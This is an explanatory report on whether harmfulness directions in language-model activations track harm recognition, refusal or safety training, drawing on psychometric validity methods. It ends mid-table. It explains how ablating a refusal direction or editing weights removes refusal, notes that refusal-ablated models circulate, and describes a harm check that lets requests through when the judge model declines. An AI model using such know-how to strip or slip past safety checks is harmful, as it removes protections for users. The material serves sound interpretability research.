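# Do harmfulness directions in language models measure harm recognition, refusal or safety training?

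## What a harmfulness direction is and what it might measure

A harmfulness direction is a direction in a language model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) along which harmful requests separate from harmless ones. Researchers find one by giving a model examples of both kinds of request and comparing the activations. They use it to flag dangerous inputs, to study jailbreaks (prompts worded so that a model answers what it would normally refuse) and to argue about what models know. Researchers disagree about what it measures, because different facts about a model can produce the same separation.

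Suppose a user asks a chat model how to make a bomb, and the model replies that it cannot help. A researcher might want to know any of three things about the model. The first is harm recognition, which is whether the model can tell this request from a harmless one, regardless of how it responds. The second is refusal tendency, which is how likely the model is to decline. The third is safety-training history, which is the set of training stages meant to prevent harmful answers that the model has been through. A single refusal isn't enough to determine any of these. Llorente-Saguer (2026) points out in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* that a model that recognises harm but fails to refuse needs a different fix from one that never recognised the harm, yet the two failures look alike in the model's replies. Models can also make the opposite mistake,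 called over-refusal, in which they decline a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one.

This report uses words like "recognises" and "knows" in a functional sense. A model knows that a request is harmful if its activations or answers carry information that separates such requests from harmless ones. It is disposed to refuse if it often refuses across many such requests. Neither statement implies consciousness or moral concern. Weng, He and colleagues (2026) use similar definitions in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*. They equate harm recognition with what a simple classifier can extract from the activations, and they measure support for refusal separately, by comparing how strongly the model's internal state favours refusing words over complying ones. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) use a model's "belief" about a request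 to mean which cluster of earlier requests its activations are closest to.

### Activations, layers and tokens

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer every token has its own list of numbers. Llama 3 8B, a widely studied open-weight model, has 32 layers and keeps 4,096 numbers per token. These numbers are activations, and the list that runs from layer to layer is the residual stream. Each layer adds to it twice:

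$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + a^{(\ell)} + m^{(\ell)}$$

Here $h^{(\ell)}$ is a token's residual stream after layer $\ell$. The term $a^{(\ell)}$ comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and $m^{(\ell)}$ comes from the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) compares the stream to a wide radio band because every component reads from it and writes its result back for later components to read.

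A list of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a direction is an arrow in that space. To find one, a researcher has to choose a layer and a token. Two choices of token recur in this literature. The instruction token is the last token of the user's request. The post-instruction token is the last token of the whole formatted prompt, just before the model answers. It comes slightly later because chat models wrap each request in a template that adds closing markers after the user's words.

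### The difference in means

The usual way to find a direction is to average the activations over a set $H$ of harmful prompts, average them over a set $B$ of harmless ones, and subtract:

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x)$$

An invented model with only two numbers per token is enough to show how this works.

| Request | Activation | Score along the direction | Response of a safety-trained model |
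|---|---|---|---|
| How to make a bomb | (5, 3) | 5.4 | refuses |
| How to steal someone's identity | (3, 5) | 5.8 | refuses |
| How to make a cake | (0, 1) | 0.8 | answers |
| How to write a cover letter | (2, −1) | 0.4 | answers |

The harmful requests average (4, 4) and the harmless ones (1, 0), so $r$ = (3, 4). Dividing $r$ by its length, 5, gives the unit vector $\hat{r}$ = (0.6, 0.8). A request's score is its activation projected onto this vector. The bomb request scores 5 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 5.4.

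AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises how well such scores separate the groups. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. In the table, the harmful prompt scores higher in all four harmful–harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 1.

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input from a model's activations. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each activation value by a learned weight and add up the results. The difference in means supplies such weights without training. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that work with probes flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tested whether a layer's activations contained information such as syntactic categories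 or sentence length. The survey also cautions that information can be present in the activations without affecting anything the model does.

Researchers can address that worry by intervening on the activations. Steering adds a direction to the activations to test how the output changes. Adding (3, 4) to the cake request moves it from (0, 1) to (3, 5), where the identity-theft request lies, so the invented model processes the two requests identically from that layer on. Ablation subtracts the part of each activation that lies along the direction, so every request scores 0. In the example, the bomb request and the cover letter then end up at the same point. If either intervention changes the model's behaviour, the direction has some causal role in producing that behaviour.

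### The refusal direction

Chat models learn much of their refusal behaviour from training that comes after they have learned to predict text. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025), on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes the usual order. Pretraining on a very large body of text comes first and produces a base model, which has had no instruction or safety training. Supervised fine-tuning then continues next-token prediction on pairs of prompts and suitable responses. Preference optimisation uses pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected, to shift the model toward the chosen kind. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains that in the variant with verifiable rewards, a fixed rule scores the responses instead of a learned reward model. Developers can include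 safety examples in any of the stages after pretraining. For example, the fine-tuning data for OLMo 2, an earlier model in the same family, include a category for safety and non-compliance.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues studied what produces refusal in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference in mean activations between 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at many layers and at the tokens following the instruction, and kept the candidate direction that best controlled refusal. Ablating that single direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. A permanent edit to the weights can have the same effect as ablation, and other people have since published refusal-ablated versions of many open models.

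Later work has qualified the claim that a single direction controls refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, identified several directions that drive refusal independently of one another. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. These directions were geometrically distinct, but steering along them led to much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing. The 2024 causal result still holds, in that the original direction does control refusal in the models tested. Arditi and colleagues left open what that direction represents. They chose "refusal direction" as a convenient label and allowed that the direction might stand for "harm" or "danger".

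### Why the contrast is ambiguous

A safety-trained model refuses nearly all the harmful prompts in such a set and answers nearly all the harmless ones, so the harmful group and the refused group are almost the same. This makes it unclear whether the direction measures harmfulness or refusal, even though the formula contrasts harmful requests with harmless ones and has no term for refusal. In the table above, sorting the requests by the last column instead of by their content gives the same two groups and the same vector, (3, 4).

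Suppose that in the invented model the first number tracks how harmful a request is and the second tracks the inclination to refuse. The direction (3, 4) then mixes the two, with somewhat more weight on refusal. Now add two requests. One asks how to kill a frozen computer process. It is harmless, but the model refuses it because of the word "kill", and its activation is (1, 4). The other is a harmful request phrased in a way that the model answers, and its activation is (4, 0). The harmless request scores 3.8 and the harmful one 2.4, so the direction ranks them in the wrong order despite its perfect AUROC on the first four prompts. Testing more prompts like those four would not have revealed the problem.

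Two papers can use the same term for directions that measure different things, or different terms for directions that measure nearly the same thing. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) subtract the average activation on 500 harmless instructions from the average on 500 harmful ones. They call the result the "refusal feature" and also describe it as a linear predictor of how harmful the input is. Llorente-Saguer does the same subtraction but calls the result a harm direction, noting that it differs from the 2024 refusal direction in where the activations are read and how the direction is validated. The harm direction is validated by its detection accuracy, and the refusal direction by its effect on refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) also computes a "refusal direction", but by comparing refused and non-refused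 prompts instead of harmful and harmless ones.

### Four readings and what they predict

Under the recognition interpretation, the model has learned from its training text which requests are dangerous, and the direction represents that knowledge. This is what people usually want a harmfulness direction to measure, and Zhao and colleagues report evidence that models encode harmfulness separately from refusal. Under the refusal interpretation, the direction represents the model's upcoming refusal, and it correlates with harm only because the model mostly refuses harmful requests.

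A less familiar possibility is that the direction measures safety training. This training may push the activations for harmful and harmless requests apart, so the size of the gap would depend on how much of it a model has had. Someone comparing two models could then mistake the one with more safety training for the one that is better at recognizing harm.

Finally, a harmfulness direction might measure an artefact, a quirk of the prompts or of the procedure. Llorente-Saguer found that the harmful instructions in AdvBench, a standard collection, all end in a full stop, while most of those in Alpaca, the usual source of harmless instructions, do not. A classifier could separate the two sets almost perfectly from the final punctuation mark alone, so Llorente-Saguer removes that punctuation before measuring anything. Mixtures of all these possibilities are probably common.

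Two situations pull the readings apart: a safety-trained model after someone has removed its refusals, and a model that never had safety training.

| If the direction reflects | After removal of refusal | Without safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Harm recognition | the separation stays | the separation is present |
| Refusal tendency | the separation shrinks or disappears | the separation is present only as far as the model refuses anyway |
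| Safety-training history | the separation can stay, since the model still had the training | the separation is weak or absent |
| An artefact of the prompts | the separation stays | the separation is present |

Neither test is enough alone. A separation that remains when the model no longer refuses could reflect either harm recognition or a lasting effect of safety training, so telling them apart also requires testing the model before safety training.

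If a researcher ablates a direction and then measures along that same direction, every prompt scores 0, so the AUROC is always 0.5. The test is informative only if the researcher fits a new direction after the ablation, or measures at a place where the ablation did not force the score to zero.

The other test cannot by itself separate recognition from refusal, because a model without safety training may still refuse. Arditi and colleagues found that base models already express the direction they had extracted from the chat versions, which counts against the idea that safety training creates it from nothing. The direction could still measure either recognition or refusal, though, because base models do refuse. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful instructions to each of three base models and counted replies that opened with stock refusal phrases.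 The base models refused 48% on average, against 90% for the matching chat models; both kinds refused about 3% of harmless requests. Recent pretraining data may contain chatbot transcripts or may have been filtered for unsafe text, either of which would make base models more like chat models. This cannot be the whole explanation, because one of the three, LLaMA 1 7B, learned from text that almost entirely predates ChatGPT and still refused about half. Comparison with a base model therefore controls for the later training stages, but it controls poorly for refusal unless one also measures how often the base model refuses.

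A larger gap in the table is that recognition and a prompt artefact lead to the same predictions in both columns, because a base model or a refusal-ablated model can detect a full stop as well as any other model can. Editing the model or choosing a different training stage therefore can't distinguish the two explanations. Distinguishing them requires different prompts, different ways of measuring, and a rule for judging how far the results should agree. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed such an approach in 1959.

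## How Campbell and Fiske test what a measure captures

Psychologists ran into this problem long before language models existed. A questionnaire written to measure honesty may pick up politeness instead, or may mostly reflect how people fill in questionnaires. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a single check for both faults. The researcher measures at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and compares all the correlations between the results. (A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together.)

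Agreement between different methods of measuring the same trait is evidence of convergent validity. A measure has discriminant validity if it does not merely track some other trait. A test lacks it if it agrees too well with a test of something else. The classic example is a test of "social intelligence" that R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its subtests, on memory, comprehension and vocabulary, correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, while each correlated at 0.31 to 0.48 with the matching subtest of an ordinary mental alertness test. The scores gave no reason to think that social intelligence was a separate ability.

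The other fault is method variance, the part of a score that comes from the measurement method rather than the trait being measured. In 1920, ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated at 0.63 with ratings of their voices, probably because raters who thought well of a teacher rated that teacher higher on everything.

With only one method, nobody can tell whether a high correlation comes from related traits or from the shared method. Campbell and Fiske give an example from a study that measured attitudes to authority with both interviews and a checklist of traits. In the interviews, people's attitudes towards their fathers and towards their bosses correlated at 0.64. That correlation fell to 0.19 or less when one score came from the interview and the other from the checklist, so the 0.64 is weak evidence of a general attitude to authority. The two methods did not even agree on the attitude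 towards the boss, where their scores correlated at −0.10. A researcher who studies harm with a single kind of probe likewise can't tell whether a correlation comes from what the probe measures or from the probe itself.

### The matrix

The table below is such a matrix for a language model, with invented numbers. The traits are harm recognition and refusal tendency, and the methods are asking the model and probing it. The cases are a few hundred prompts, and each prompt gets four scores from the same model:

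- **Asked recognition:** how likely the model is to say yes when asked whether the request is harmful.
- **Asked refusal:** how likely it is to say yes when asked whether it would decline the request.
- **Probed recognition:** the score from a probe trained to separate harmful requests from harmless ones.
- **Probed refusal:** the score from a probe trained to separate requests that the model declined from requests that it answered.

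| | Asked recognition | Asked refusal | Probed recognition | Probed refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked recognition | (0.70) | | | |
| Asked refusal | 0.45 | (0.70) | | |
| Probed recognition | **0.50** | 0.35 | (0.90) | |
| Probed refusal | 0.30 | **0.55** | 0.70 | (0.90) |

The numbers in brackets form the reliability diagonal. Each is the correlation between two nearly identical measurements of one trait, such as those from the same question in slightly different words, or from a second probe trained on fresh examples. The numbers in bold form the validity diagonal, and each is the correlation between measurements of the same trait by different methods. Campbell and Fiske describe reliability and validity as regions on one continuum, which runs from agreement between methods that are as similar as possible (reliability) to agreement between methods that are as different as possible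 (validity).

The remaining entries compare recognition with refusal. Two of them, 0.45 for asking and 0.70 for probing, use the same method for both traits. With more traits, these entries form a triangle next to each reliability diagonal, which Campbell and Fiske call the heterotrait-monomethod triangle (different traits, same method). The other two, 0.35 and 0.30, compare measurements that differ in both trait and method. They lie on either side of the validity diagonal, in the heterotrait-heteromethod triangles.

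### The four criteria

Campbell and Fiske judge a matrix by four criteria:

1. The correlations on the validity diagonal should be significantly different from zero and large enough to justify going on.
2. Each of them should be higher than the correlations in its row and column between measures that share neither trait nor method.
3. A measure should correlate more strongly with a different method's measure of the same trait than with its own method's measure of a different trait.
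4. The traits should be related to one another in the same pattern within every method and across methods.

The first is about convergent validity and the other three are about discriminant validity.

The invented matrix meets the first criterion, because asking and probing correlate at 0.50 for recognition and 0.55 for refusal. It meets the second, because both numbers exceed 0.35 and 0.30. It fails the third, because the recognition probe correlates more strongly with the refusal probe (0.70) than with the model's own answers about harm (0.50). The fourth can't be tested here, because a pattern of correlations needs at least three traits, and two traits have only one correlation between them within each method.

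Treating the 0.50 as validation of the recognition probe looks premature given the rest of the matrix, though a researcher who had computed only that figure might well have published it as validation. If recognition and refusal were as closely related in this model as the 0.70 implies, they should also correlate strongly when one is measured by asking and the other by probing. Those correlations are only 0.30 and 0.35, which suggests that much of the 0.70 comes from the probing itself, perhaps because both probes read the same layer and token.

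A measure that fails the third criterion can still have some value. Campbell and Fiske thought such failures were typical of research on individual differences, and method variance exceeded trait variance in most of the matrices they collected. Some of their best data were ratings of 124 trainee clinical psychologists by the trainees themselves, by teammates who had lived with them for six days, and by assessment staff. Even in these data, self-ratings and teammates' ratings of assertiveness correlated at only 0.46.

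Campbell and Fiske list three possible explanations when two methods do not agree at all: neither method measures the trait, only one does, or the trait is not a single thing. The third could be true of harm recognition, since a model might use one set of features when asked to classify a request and another when deciding how to respond.

### Correcting for unreliable measures

Random error lowers correlations, so a noisy measure can fail the criteria because of its noise alone. The usual correction, which Rönkkö and Cho (2022), in *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity*, set out along with its problems, divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

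$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{XY}}{\sqrt{r_X\, r_Y}}$$

In the invented matrix, asked recognition has a reliability of 0.70 and probed recognition 0.90. Correcting for this raises their agreement from 0.50 to 0.50 / √(0.70 × 0.90) = 0.63. The correlation between the two probes rises less, from 0.70 to 0.78, because both probes are already reliable. The recognition probe still fails because 0.63 is below 0.78, but the margin is smaller. If asked recognition had a reliability of only 0.40, the corrected agreement would be 0.83 and the probe would pass. Whether a probe passes can therefore depend on how consistently the model answers a question when the wording changes.

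Campbell and Fiske reprint a real matrix of the same size, from a test that used verbal and pictorial questions to measure mechanical and electrical knowledge. The last column shows their numbers after the correction.

| Comparison | Observed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical knowledge, verbal and pictorial | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Electrical knowledge, verbal and pictorial | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Mechanical and electrical, both verbal | 0.63 | 0.79 |
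| Mechanical and electrical, both pictorial | 0.64 | 0.86 |

The correlations between measures that differ in both subject and question type were 0.49 and 0.45, so the observed matrix meets the first two criteria. It fails the third criterion before and after correction.

The correction formula assumes that the errors in the two scores are unrelated. But two probes trained on the same activations from the same prompts probably share errors, because an oddity in the prompts can push both scores the same way. Campbell and Fiske noticed the same effect in ratings, where shared errors raised the correlations within a method while independent errors lowered the correlations across methods. The formula corrects for the decrease caused by independent errors, but not for the increase caused by shared ones.

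### Later criticisms and replacements

The criteria give no exact thresholds for what counts as "large enough to justify going on" or for how many exceptions are tolerable in a matrix with hundreds of entries. Campbell and Fiske deliberately left this to the researcher's judgement. They considered summary statistics neither necessary nor appropriate at that stage, because they wanted people to use the matrix to improve their tests, not to pass final judgement on them.

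In *Methodology Review*, Schmitt and Stults reported later objections to Campbell and Fiske's criteria. Critics objected that judging a matrix by eye does not measure how far it meets the criteria, and that the criteria do not separate method variance from random error. Critics also pointed out that the criteria implicitly assume that methods are uncorrelated with one another and with the traits, and that each method affects all traits equally.

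The main reply was confirmatory factor analysis. It treats each score as the sum of a trait part, a method part and random error, and estimates the size of each from the whole matrix. It also estimates how much the methods overlap, instead of assuming that they don't. Schmitt and Stults preferred this approach, but the full model needs at least three traits and three methods. A matrix of that size has 45 distinct entries, and the model has 42 unknowns. A matrix of two traits by two methods, like the one above, has only 10 entries, while the trait, method and error terms alone have 12 unknowns, so the model can be fitted to it only with extra assumptions.

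Even large matrices cause difficulties. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* that the full model often fails to reach a solution or produces impossible values such as negative variances, even on simulated data built to suit it. Experts disagree on which simplified version to use instead. Marsh and colleagues therefore return to the 1959 criteria, but they apply them to correlations that a factor model has corrected for error and calculate a standard error for each comparison.

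Their data come from 18,047 school pupils in four countries. Pupils' confidence in mathematics correlated at 0.51 with their confidence in physics and at 0.35 with their practical motivation to study mathematics. The difference of 0.16 has a standard error of 0.015, so confidence clearly meets the third criterion in this comparison, without anyone judging by eye. Researchers could do the same for language models with several wordings of each question and several separately trained probes.

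The same example shows that researchers partly choose what to call a "trait" and what to call a "method". If the trait is attitude to the school subject, and confidence and motivation are two methods of measuring it, the difference becomes −0.16 and the matrix fails the test. Campbell and Fiske had already noted that a response habit one tester wants to remove may be the trait another wants to study. Similarly, a probe that someone studying harm recognition should reject may suit a researcher who wants to predict refusals.

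Many researchers have only one method, so they use other tests of discriminant validity. Rönkkö and Cho compare several of these tests and find that a common one, the Fornell-Larcker criterion, is severely biased towards finding problems. Another, the heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT), is an old form of the corrected correlation under a new name. It assumes that all the items in a scale reflect the trait equally well. *HTMT2* (Roemer, Schuberth and Henseler, 2021) revises the ratio to relax this assumption.

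Rönkkö and Cho propose estimating the corrected correlation with a factor model and grading the upper end of its 95% confidence interval. A value below 0.8 shows no sign of a problem, 0.8 to 0.9 indicates a marginal problem, 0.9 to 1 a moderate one, and 1 or above a severe one. They warn against applying these limits mechanically. Biological sex and gender identity can correlate above 0.99 in a population but are different things. A thermometer that works only above freezing and one that works only below it would correlate at about 0.45, although both measure temperature.

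A simpler test needs only one measure. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) builds on the idea that a measure of one thing should predict outcomes related to that thing better than outcomes related to something else. For a harmfulness direction, the test would compare how well its scores predict people's judgements of harm with how well they predict the model's refusals, on prompts where those judgements and refusals disagree.

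These statistics can't correct for methods that are too similar. In the test of mechanical and electrical knowledge, a general factor common to all four measures accounted for 61% of the systematic variance, by one estimate. That factor could be real technical ability or skill at multiple-choice tests, since all the questions had that format. Asking and probing overlap in a similar way because they use the same prompts and the same network. If the harmful prompts in a collection differ from the harmless ones in some irrelevant way that affects both methods, every correlation in the matrix may rise, including the validity diagonal. Campbell and Fiske treated independence as a matter of degree and looked at how far the validity diagonal stands above the entries that share neither trait nor method. This comparison helps only when the overlap raises both sets of entries by about the same amount,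 so it is better to include more than one collection of prompts.

### Matrices for language models

Researchers have applied the method to language models, mostly to personality tests and benchmarks. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) compared two standard personality questionnaires. It counted a trait as distinct if the questionnaires' agreement on it exceeded its correlations with other traits by more than 0.40 on average. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used a matrix to compare a new questionnaire for models with an established personality test. Two questionnaires are rather similar methods, so by Campbell and Fiske's 1959 standard their agreement is closer to reliability than to validity. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes more varied methods, such as asking a question directly, paraphrasing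 it and asking it in another language.

In the largest application of this method, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks of capability and safety and dropped eight whose rankings were uninformative or unreliable. They then checked whether benchmarks meant to measure the same concept rank the models in the same order. Refusal benchmarks often did not, and some correlations between them were near or below zero.

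Desai and colleagues estimated how much a shared concept and a shared scoring format each added to the correlation between pairs of benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. Format, a source of method variance, had a coefficient of 0.275, compared with 0.138 for concept. When they distinguished only between benchmarks scored by another language model and all the rest, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared. One multiple-choice refusal benchmark grouped with other multiple-choice tests instead of with the other refusal benchmarks. Campbell and Fiske's third criterion is designed to detect this failure, although the benchmarks do not form the complete grid of concepts and methods that the 1959 design requires.

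Desai and colleagues also found that models that refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more harmless ones. If the models differed mainly in how well they recognise harm, those that recognise it better should refuse more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones. The result suggests that they differ more in a general readiness to refuse.

The closest work to a matrix for probes concerns text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) recommends that researchers who use embeddings to measure social concepts first list irrelevant features that might interfere, such as topic, style and length, and then report convergent and discriminant evidence. There may be no published matrix that crosses traits with probes or steering directions. The studies of personality and benchmarks use the models' answers, not their activations.

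### One matrix over prompts and one comparison over checkpoints

Every correlation needs a set of cases that vary. The cases were usually people for Campbell and Fiske. They are models for Desai and colleagues, and prompts given to one model in the invented matrix. The choice of cases determines which properties a matrix can include.

Recognition and refusal vary from prompt to prompt, but a model's safety-training history is the same for every prompt. Calculating a correlation involves dividing by the spread of each score. Training history has zero spread across prompts, so its correlation with recognition or refusal is undefined. A single correlation matrix over prompts therefore can't include all three properties. Training history varies only between models, or between checkpoints saved while training one model.

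Using models as the cases throughout would formally solve the problem, but it would change what the correlation between recognition and refusal measures. Across prompts, the correlation indicates whether a model refuses the requests it recognises as harmful, whereas across models it indicates whether models that recognise harm better also refuse more often. The first correlation could be strongly positive in every model while the second is zero.

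The design therefore needs two parts. The first is a matrix of recognition and refusal across prompts within one model. Besides the usual harmful and harmless prompts, the matrix needs harmless requests that the model refuses and harmful ones that it answers. The usual contrast alone has much the same defect as a study that Rönkkö and Cho describe, which samples only blonde men and dark-haired women, making it impossible to separate the effects of hair colour from those of gender.

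Two more of Campbell and Fiske's recommendations apply here. The cases should cover a wide range on every trait, because a narrow range lowers correlations, and lowers them unevenly if some traits have a narrower range than others. The matrix should also include traits that ought to be unrelated. For prompts, one such trait could be how technical the request is, which a researcher could also measure by asking and by probing. If a harm probe correlates strongly with a probe for technical content, something is wrong with the probes or the prompts. Adding a third trait would also make the fourth criterion usable.

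The second part compares checkpoints on a fixed set of prompts, as in the invented example below. The last column shows the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts, relative to the spread within each group.

| Checkpoint | Safety stages completed | Harm judgements correct | Harmful requests refused | Gap between averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 90% | 40% | 2.0 |
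| After fine-tuning | 1 | 90% | 80% | 3.1 |
| After preference optimisation | 2 | 91% | 95% | 4.0 |
| Final model with refusal removed | 2 | 90% | 5% | 3.9 |

In the first three rows, the gap grows while recognition stays flat, so the gap is not a good measure of how well the model recognises harm. Refusal and training history increase together in those rows, so their effects cannot be separated there. In the last row, refusals almost disappear but the gap hardly changes, which suggests a lasting effect of training.

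This comparison is weaker than a full Campbell-Fiske matrix. Training history comes from the developer's records, and there is no second method to check it against. The checkpoints are few, and each inherits most of its weights from the one before, so any two quantities that grow during training will appear related. A useful control is a copy of the model trained for just as long on data without safety examples. If the gap grows equally in that copy, safety training is not the cause. Repeating the prompt matrix at every checkpoint also helps, since a probe might measure mostly recognition in the base model and mostly refusal in the finished one.

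### What interventions add

The 1959 matrix contains only correlations, but the reasoning behind it is partly causal. Rönkkö and Cho observe that Campbell and Fiske assumed that a trait is a source of variation in the scores. Changing the trait and seeing whether the scores change would test that assumption directly, but psychologists can rarely change one trait, such as a child's honesty, while leaving everything else about the person unchanged.

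Researchers can do something close to it with a language model by steering the model, or pruning it by setting selected weights to zero, and then rerunning the same prompts. This can settle cases that correlations leave open. Suppose recognition and refusal correlate at 0.95 across prompts by every available method, which is at least a moderate problem under Rönkkö and Cho's limits. If pruning then stops the model from refusing but leaves its judgements about harm as accurate as before, recognition and refusal cannot be the same property.

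The result is harder to interpret if refusals and harm judgements deteriorate together, because the two may depend on the same mechanism or the edit may have damaged the model more broadly. Researchers therefore need controls, such as steering with a random direction of the same length, pruning the same number of random weights, and testing the edited model on unrelated tasks.

If a model refuses because it recognises harm, interfering with recognition will also reduce refusals. A direction that controls refusal could therefore represent either harm recognition or the tendency to refuse. To tell which, a researcher has to measure both harm judgements and refusals after the intervention. Removing recognition should affect both, while removing only the tendency to refuse should leave harm judgements intact. The measures of recognition and refusal must already be valid for this comparison to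 work.

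## Measuring recognition and refusal from what a model says

The simplest measures of harm recognition and refusal use only a model's replies. A researcher can measure recognition by asking the model whether a request is harmful, and refusal by sending the request and checking whether the model refuses. Both scores depend on how the researcher words the prompt and interprets the reply, and each can partly reflect the other trait.

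### Asking the model about harm

The most direct method is to ask the model a yes-or-no question. Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests*, asked eight models whether fulfilling a request would involve research misconduct. The requests came from SciIntBench, a benchmark of 270 research scenarios with five versions each. Four versions are requests for help with misconduct, ordered from most overt to most covert, and the fifth is a legitimate request in the same situation. The models labelled 92% of the misconduct requests as misconduct, but they also labelled about one in four legitimate requests that way, so part of the 92% reflects a general tendency to answer yes.

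A model can also refuse to answer the question. In *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), a Claude model assigned to judge other models' replies to harmful requests declined to judge 34 of 800 cases. A scoring rule can count such a refusal as a judgement that the request is harmless. *Why Not Act on What You Know?* (2025) describes a check that asks "Does this describe harmful behaviour?" and blocks the request only if the reply contains "yes, this is harmful", so the request gets through if the model refuses to discuss it.

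Asking for an explanation of the risk makes a lucky guess less likely. Bugaud (2026), in *Unpredictable Safety*, wrote 140 scenarios in two versions. In the first, someone such as an auditor asks the model to identify a harm and recommend protections. In the second, the user wants help committing it. A judge model scored the explanations from 1 to 5. Because the first version states that there is a harm to find, a good explanation shows that the model can describe the harm when prompted, but not that it would notice the harm unprompted. General knowledge and fluent writing can also raise the score, so it makes sense to score detection and explanation separately, as the pruning experiments described later do.

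Researchers can use a model's harm ratings to rank requests by severity. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, had four models rate the harm of 300 requests from 1 to 5. A ranking removes the effect of a model's general readiness to say yes, because a model that rates everything one point too high still produces the same order. However, it doesn't show where the model separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The order may also depend on how openly each request states its purpose. For example, the most covert SciIntBench requests seek help with the same misconduct as the overt ones but sound milder.

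### Deciding what counts as a refusal

The simplest way to score refusal is to search replies for stock phrases such as "I can't help with that". This works well on formulaic refusals. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) compared a phrase matcher with a panel of three judge models on 150 prompts, and the two agreed on 97.3% of them. All four disagreements were hedged refusals that the phrase matcher missed.

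Refusal phrases go out of date, though. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, while those from early 2026 did so in 0 to 4%. A phrase list built around "sorry" would wrongly show a collapse in refusals. Phrase lists can also count a harmful answer as a refusal, when a model opens with a stock refusal, continues with "but" or "however", and then supplies the harmful content. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (Chu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives this pattern as a reason not to rely on phrases.

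A judge model reads the whole reply, but its verdict depends on the definition of refusal in its instructions, and published definitions conflict. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) counts a refusing sentence as a refusal even if the requested content follows. *SomaliBench Eval* counts a disclaimer followed by real instructions as compliance. The instructions to human annotators in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) define a refusal as a reply that declines or contains no usable harmful content, so a willing but incompetent answer counts as a refusal.

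| Reply to a harmful request | If a refusal is any refusing sentence | If a refusal is any reply without usable harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Declines and stops | refused | refused |
| Declines, then gives full instructions | refused | complied |
| Tries to help but gets everything wrong | complied | refused |
| Switches to a safe topic without declining | complied | refused |

Clarifying questions cause a similar problem because standard evaluations often score them as refusals, as Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) point out in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*.

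Whether partial refusals count as refusals can change which model appears better at predicting its own behavior. Gondil asked models to predict whether they would refuse a request and then checked the predictions. When partial refusals counted, GPT-5.2 was correct 88.9% of the time and Llama 3.1 405B 80.0%. When only full refusals counted, GPT-5.2 fell to 56.8% and Llama stayed at 79.7%. GPT-5.2 often declines part of a request and helps with the rest, whereas Llama tends to either refuse entirely or help fully.

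Scales avoid sorting such replies into only two categories. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) grades replies on five levels, from a direct answer to a refusal that also rules out safe, related requests. Bugaud instead gives each reply two scores, one for the strength of the refusal and one for the quality of the harmful guidance. On requests for help with scientific fraud, 43.7% of replies were strong refusals and 69.7% gave substantive guidance. These figures add up to 113%, so at least 13% of replies did both.

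Capability confounds a usefulness score, because a weak model that tries to help with everything can look safer than a strong model that refuses half the time. The refusal score is also less reliable than the judgment of whether the model complied. When a second judge model rescored a sample of the model replies in Bugaud's study, its compliance judgments matched the first judge's for 94.9% of replies, but its refusal scores matched exactly for only 41.3%.

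### Kinds of refusal

Even a perfect judge of refusal would be lumping together several behaviours. Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models and classified the replies in three layers. The first layer records what the model did, whatever it announced: it complied fully in 17% of cases and partly in 4%, and did not comply in 77%. (A provider's safety filter blocked the other 2%.) The second layer records the reason for not complying:

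| Reason | Share of non-compliant replies |
|---|---|
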